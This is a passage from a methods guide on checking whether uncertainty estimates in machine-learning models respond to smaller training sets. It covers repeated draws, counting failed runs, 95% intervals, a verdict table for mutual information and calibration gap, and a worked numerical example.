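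3. **Repeat the experiment over training sets and seeds.** Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, used seven random draws of training and test data at each of three training sizes from 50 to 200. For MNIST, five separate sets of 10,000 are a reasonable start. On small tables, 50 draws are affordable. Zhan and colleagues' whole study, with about 6,600 combinations of method, dataset, size and draw, took about nine hours on one graphics processor.
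4. **Report all three questions for every draw:** whether uncertainty rose, whether it matches the error rate, and whether it is higher for the errors.
5. **Count failed runs.** With 30 synthetic examples, SWAG trained successfully in only 58% of the draws, and its published scores leave out the rest. A user with one small dataset can't discard it and draw another.
6. **Calculate 95% intervals** for the rise in mutual information and for the growth of the calibration gap, using one value per training set. Then read off the verdict.

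| Rise in mutual information | Growth of the calibration gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Whole interval above the smallest rise that counts | Whole interval within the tolerance | Responds |
| Whole interval above the smallest rise that counts | Whole interval above the tolerance | Responds too little |
| Whole interval below the smallest rise that counts | Any | Does not respond |
| Any other case | Any other case | Cannot tell |

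The verdict is also "cannot tell" if accuracy hardly fell or the reference method's uncertainty didn't rise. In either case, a smaller training set is more useful than more repetitions. If mutual information doesn't rise but confidence falls as much as accuracy, the problem may be how the formula splits the uncertainty. The table doesn't cover the third question, which must be answered separately.

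For example, suppose five training sets give rises in mutual information of 0.010, 0.024, 0.018, 0.031 and 0.017 bits. The mean is 0.020 and the standard deviation 0.0079. With five values, the 95% interval is

$$0.020 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{0.0079}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.020 \pm 0.010.$$

If the smallest rise that counts is 0.005 bits, the method has responded. If the calibration gap also grew by 1.3 to 2.3 points and the tolerance was 0.5 points, the verdict is "responds too little". If the smallest rise that counts were 0.015 bits instead, the verdict would be "cannot tell", because the interval includes values above and below that threshold. With only two training sets and the same standard deviation, the interval would be ±0.071 bits, which is too wide for any verdict on a rise of this size.
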